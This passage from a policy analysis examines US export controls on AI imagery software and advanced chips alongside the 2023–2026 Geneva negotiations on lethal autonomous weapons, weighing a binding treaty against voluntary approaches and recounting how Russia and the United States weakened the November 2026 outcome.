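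The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have announced that the control had ended. Its catalog of 2023 rules, *Published 2023* (2023), contains no renewal or replacement. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still includes the entry, which could mislead an exporter, but it gives January 6, 2023 as the date on which the software would become EAR99. The amendment history stops in January 2022. A copy that CustomsMobile checked in June 2026, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, has the same dates. It also still includes an epoxy whose control was due to end in 2016, so an entry can stay in print long after its date has passed.

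In June 2026, the regulation on *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still provided for the automatic drop to EAR99, so the software is almost certainly EAR99 today unless a particular program fits another entry. The control ended a month before American diplomats launched the Political Declaration in February 2023.

There is no public evidence that the rule slowed any military's work on autonomous weapons. Neither extension notice has figures on how many licenses companies requested or BIS refused. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, circulated a summary of the criteria to its staff in *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*. This is evidence of compliance work, but it doesn't show whether the rule kept the software from any foreign military.

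### The later controls on chips

BIS has since put far more effort into restricting advanced chips and has been more open about the military purpose. It introduced broad chip controls in October 2022 and revised them a year later to further restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernizing its military. When it blacklisted 13 Chinese entities in October 2023, it wrote that advanced chips could provide AI capabilities for "advanced weapons systems", weapons of mass destruction and surveillance.

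The chip rules target the computing power behind large AI models and don't single out autonomous weapons. A military might use those models for intelligence, planning or cyberattacks as well as for drones, while a small model that recognizes tanks may need much less computing power. BIS targeted drones more directly in February 2023, when it imposed controls on parts bound for Iran to weaken Iran's drone program and Russia's use of Iranian drones in Ukraine. Those controls covered some low-tech EAR99 parts and certain foreign-made goods.

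The chip policy has also changed direction more than once. In January 2026 BIS replaced a presumption that it would refuse sales of certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that exporters must, among other conditions, certify that there are enough chips for American customers and guard against unauthorized remote use. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This commercial and strategic argument fits poorly with the 2023 warning about weapons.

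Ten months later BIS tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, that requires a license for advanced chips destined for data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the data center is located and whether the customer runs a shopping app or makes weapons. The rule also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them.

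In the same rule, BIS removed a control on exporting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Biden administration had issued that control in January 2025 as part of a wider framework, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. So by December 2026 the United States restricted access to the chips used to train powerful models, but had dropped its specific controls on model weights and on the imagery software covered by the 2020 rule.

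### Could export controls do a treaty's work?

One argument for relying on export controls is that they can take effect quickly. BIS's imagery rule took effect the day it was published, when the Geneva talks had already gone on for almost six years. The United States can also impose export controls without other countries' agreement, and without trusting a rival's promise about weapons that are hard to inspect. If Russia or China would refuse to join a treaty, or would join and cheat, denying them a useful component may achieve more than asking them for restraint.

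But withholding a component works only on buyers who can't get it elsewhere. The imagery rule did not stop a French or Chinese programmer from writing similar software, and the regulations generally exempt software that its makers have published for anyone to download. In the rule, BIS did not assess what foreign programs could already do. Chips are a better target because they are much harder to copy than a training method, but some still reach restricted buyers. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule but said that China had exploited the loopholes "for years".

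Defenders can reply that a control with loopholes still delays a rival and raises its expenses, and that regulators can close the loopholes as they find them. They can also point to coordination with allies. BIS has long called multilateral controls preferable and has noted that they put American companies on equal terms with competitors in other Wassenaar states. If France and Japan had adopted the imagery control, a buyer would have had fewer countries to buy from.

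Coordinating controls, however, again requires other countries' consent. Wassenaar changes its lists by consensus, the Geneva talks also operate by consensus, and Russia is a member of both. According to a report described by the trade publication WorldECR (2024), Russia values its Wassenaar membership partly because it can veto proposals that would harm its interests. Some like-minded countries have responded by adopting parallel controls on quantum computers and semiconductors outside Wassenaar. This is the defenders' best answer, since a few countries that dominate a supply chain can restrict it without Russia's agreement. This approach is less promising for ordinary image recognition, which no small group of countries dominates.

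Even a perfect export control would not address the main subject of the treaty debate. In the earlier example of a crew that sends a loitering munition to find armored vehicles on a road, a control might keep a foreign army from buying a tool to train the munition's software. It would not affect an American crew, and it would not require a licensed foreign buyer to keep a person able to call off the attack. BIS could attach conditions to a particular license, but the review test for the imagery software concerned the regional balance of power, so strengthening an ally's autonomous weapons might have counted in favor of a sale.

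American officials can fairly answer that the law of war already governs how armies use these weapons, and that export controls were never meant to. But that makes the controls a supplement to rules on use, whether those rules come from existing law or a new treaty. BIS already uses export controls as a supplement for other weapons. In 2023 it updated its lists to match decisions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments also restrict those weapons by treaty, and have not had to choose between treaties and export controls.

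## The case for a binding treaty and the points on which the two sides part

Supporters of a treaty generally want to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that users cannot understand, predict or control, and to regulate the rest. The Red Cross (ICRC) again called for such a treaty in November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on UN conference documents. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to agree on binding rules by the end of that year. By August, 130 countries had expressed support for a legally binding instrument, according to the count in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

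### What a treaty would ban and allow

The case for banning unpredictable weapons starts from commanders' existing duties. A commander can't judge whether an attack is proportionate without some idea of what the weapon will hit. If a drone kept learning during its mission, its targeting software might differ from the version testers approved, and nobody could predict whether it would attack a bus.

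The ban on targeting people rests mainly on a moral objection to letting machines decide who dies. A second, practical argument is that a tank has a recognizable shape, but whether a person is a fighter often depends on what that person is doing, and a fighter who surrenders becomes protected at that moment.

The best guide to what many governments might accept is the "rolling text", a draft that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the Geneva expert group, proposed in 2024 and revised as delegations argued over it. The version of December 18, 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts:

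1. a definition, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand;
2. a statement that the law of war applies in full and places its obligations on states and people;
3. prohibitions, followed by a requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for other weapons;
4. legal reviews, testing, training and measures against bias throughout a weapon's life;
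5. responsibility, including a duty to investigate possible violations internally.

The prohibitions cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, attacks on civilians, and any use whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. For other weapons, states should limit target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

Under this draft, a crew could still legally send a loitering munition to destroy armored vehicles along a road, but only if they could anticipate and limit its effects. They should also confine it to a defined area and time. They might not need a way to call it back, because the draft allows a self-destruct mechanism instead of a switch-off command. A warship's automatic gun would also remain legal.

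The draft does not ban weapons that target people, which Stop Killer Robots considers a serious omission. The closest provision recommends that states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out attacks on soldiers, but the provision is worded as a "should" and would not be an obligation.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States says nobody has shown that existing law leaves a gap. The ICRC replies that it does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

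Treaty supporters can point to a real gap in the law on weapons that target people. The law of war lets armed forces attack enemy fighters and does not expressly require a human to select each one. The two sides disagree about whether this is a problem. The United States would accept a weapon that selects people as targets without a human if its users obeyed the law, particularly if it were more precise than the alternatives. Human Rights Watch objects to a machine making the decision at all, so better data on accuracy would not settle the argument.

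The gap is narrower for unpredictable weapons, because existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Treaty supporters answer that writing the rule down would still help, since governments interpret the law differently. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript.

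According to a United Nations transcript from September 4, Turkey's delegate accepted the expert group's report on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard. The delegate added that Turkey would conduct legal reviews only as far as its own obligations required. Neither Turkey nor the United States has joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed targeting rules and requires legal reviews of new weapons. "Existing law" therefore differs somewhat from country to country, which is a good argument for clarifying it, but a treaty would have to settle the points on which these governments differ.

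States have added to the general rules before. In 1995 they adopted a CCW protocol against blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. But a blinding laser is much easier to define than autonomy, which can be a feature of a missile, a drone or a ship.

### Does a flexible standard hold up under pressure?

Supporters of a treaty fear that, without a fixed minimum of human judgment, commanders who want speed will accept less and less of it. Their best-known evidence is the reported use of Lavender, an Israeli AI targeting system, in Gaza, where human reviews of its targets reportedly took about 20 seconds each.

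The figure comes from a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Israel's military disputed its account. Even if the account is accurate, it describes one army in one war, operating under Israeli rules rather than Directive 3000.09. The episode still gives the fear some support, but the rolling text would not have covered Lavender, which only recommended targets. The text's call for states to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, applies only to autonomous weapons. To prevent another case like Lavender, a treaty would also have to cover software that advises humans.

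The war in Ukraine has created a different pressure toward autonomy, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, in which humans chose the targets but the drones could finish a strike alone after losing contact. Such a drone can count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. Letting it choose the target too may require only a software change, and enemy jamming gives an army a strong reason to make that change.

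Supporters also doubt that a government will keep to rules it can rewrite. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits in February 2026 as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes further than the evidence, because the Pentagon refused to let a supplier set the limits but left its own human judgment standard in place. Still, supporters are right that one administration can loosen a directive without asking other governments, while leaving a treaty is a public act that those governments can respond to.

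### Can anyone verify compliance?

The rolling text provides for no inspectors and relies on each state's own legal reviews and investigations. It encourages states to share their practices. Turkey insisted in September that nothing in the group's report should require countries to hand over source code or training data. Even an inspector with full access might learn little, because a drone's owner could install an autonomous mode the day after the inspection.

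Mark Tsagas, a law lecturer at the University of East London, argues that states fear giving an advantage to less responsible enemies, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*. A treaty without verification would do little to reduce that fear, which is a serious weakness if rivals expect each other to cheat.

But the American alternatives are hard to verify too. Outsiders can't check whether a commander exercised judgment in good faith, or whether a country that endorsed the Political Declaration really tests its software. The difficulty of verification is therefore a reason to expect less from a treaty, but it doesn't favor a voluntary declaration. A treaty could still change what law-abiding governments buy and how they train their troops.

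### Is a treaty worth having without the main military powers?

Landmines are the usual precedent for a binding treaty. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* explains that a CCW protocol restricts mines, while the separate 1997 Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines. A 2008 treaty bans cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban.

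The treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines have had mixed results. A 2026 review paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions claims that the treaty has strengthened the global norm against these weapons, but acknowledges slower accessions, one withdrawal, and continued use, transfer and production. Some European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. Although most members have stayed, these departures support the American worry that states abandon restraint when they expect to fight an enemy who rejects it.

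Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to ban effectively than mines. Investigators can find and identify a mine, so a ban can stigmatize those who use mines. After a drone strike, the wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. A treaty limited to willing states might still prevent some accidents and abuses by its members, but the two precedents give little reason to expect it to restrain Russia or the United States in a major war.

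### How Geneva weakened the text in September 2026

The expert group's mandate was to agree on "elements" of a future instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. In March, Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegations would reach agreement by deleting paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization.

At the last session, from August 31 to September 4, most delegations supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to diplomatic sources cited by Le Poidevin (2026) in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States also formally lobbied at least six governments, which one diplomat took as a sign that it wanted an agreement.

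The group adopted a report by consensus on September 4. The report kept the provisions on human command, limits to targets, time and area, and human responsibility. But the ICRC noted that it left out a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, despite wide support for one. The requirement that states make sure they could stop or neutralize a weapon now applied only where feasible.

The new definition also excluded attacks in which the people in charge decide the specific target and the timing. In den Bosch reads "specific group of targets" as meaning almost the same as in the Pentagon's glossary, so a class of targets would not qualify. Unlike the Pentagon, the group defined these weapons by what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended.

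In den Bosch called the outcome "monumental". Austria said it fell well below its expectations and blamed last-minute changes by "a few delegations". Neither Austria nor Le Poidevin's sources said which deletions were American and which were Russian.

### The November conference

The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, was to decide the next step. Pressure for a treaty had grown beforehand. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarizing The Guardian, reports that 50 states called for a mandate to negotiate one on October 22. A week later, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted no, and China abstained.

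In a paper dated November 4, the United States proposed five more years of talks toward a non-binding document. It argued that governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The conference chair proposed negotiating one within two years. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument but leaving its legal status open.

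| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Two-year plan | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

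Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This count measures support at the conference better than the 163 votes for the resolution in New York, because a government could vote for the resolution without committing itself to a treaty.

The most detailed account of the closed meetings is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the key parts of the two-year plan in brackets to mark wording still in dispute. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".

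The treaty's supporters made repeated concessions. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft text called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 the text had dropped both, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

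In Løvold's account, the last objections were Russia's, although the headline blames both countries. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States had opposed a binding mandate from the start, and Løvold says that it helped Russia gradually weaken the text during the week. It is unclear whether the United States would have vetoed the 2 a.m. version, which it could have accepted without agreeing to a treaty. The final document does not name the countries that objected.

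The United States got much of what it wanted, since no country is committed to binding rules. But it did not get its five-year timetable or a decision that the result must be non-binding. The expert group must now write the instrument instead of listing elements for one, and recommend in 2028 whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while conceding that the glass could look half empty. Her optimism depends on the objectors changing their minds, because the group still works by consensus.

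### Routes outside the consensus rule

Some supporters have given up on consensus. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots had already argued in August that the forum mattered less than starting negotiations.

One option is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a state propose a protocol to the UN Secretary-General. The Secretary-General must then convene a conference open to all countries if a majority of CCW members, 65 of the 128, agree. By August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 members that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, though not all of them would necessarily support using Article 8. Opponents could still claim a veto at the new conference, because Article 8 provides for the adoption of new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus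 in 1980.

The UN General Assembly could avoid that problem by starting negotiations by majority vote. Willing governments could also organize their own talks, as some did on landmines. In den Bosch warned in March of a breakaway treaty, according to Le Poidevin.

The main objection to negotiating a treaty outside the CCW is that it would leave out the countries that make the most advanced weapons. Russia calls other forums counterproductive, and Britain considers the CCW uniquely suited to the subject. 日本時事新聞 argues that if the United States, China, Russia and North Korea stayed out, a treaty would bind Japan and leave its neighbors' weapons unregulated.

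The same could happen with a CCW protocol, because it binds only the states that join. The CCW's advantage is that the major powers help write the text, which may make them more willing to accept it. Treaty supporters who want to negotiate elsewhere have concluded that this advantage no longer justifies giving those powers a veto.
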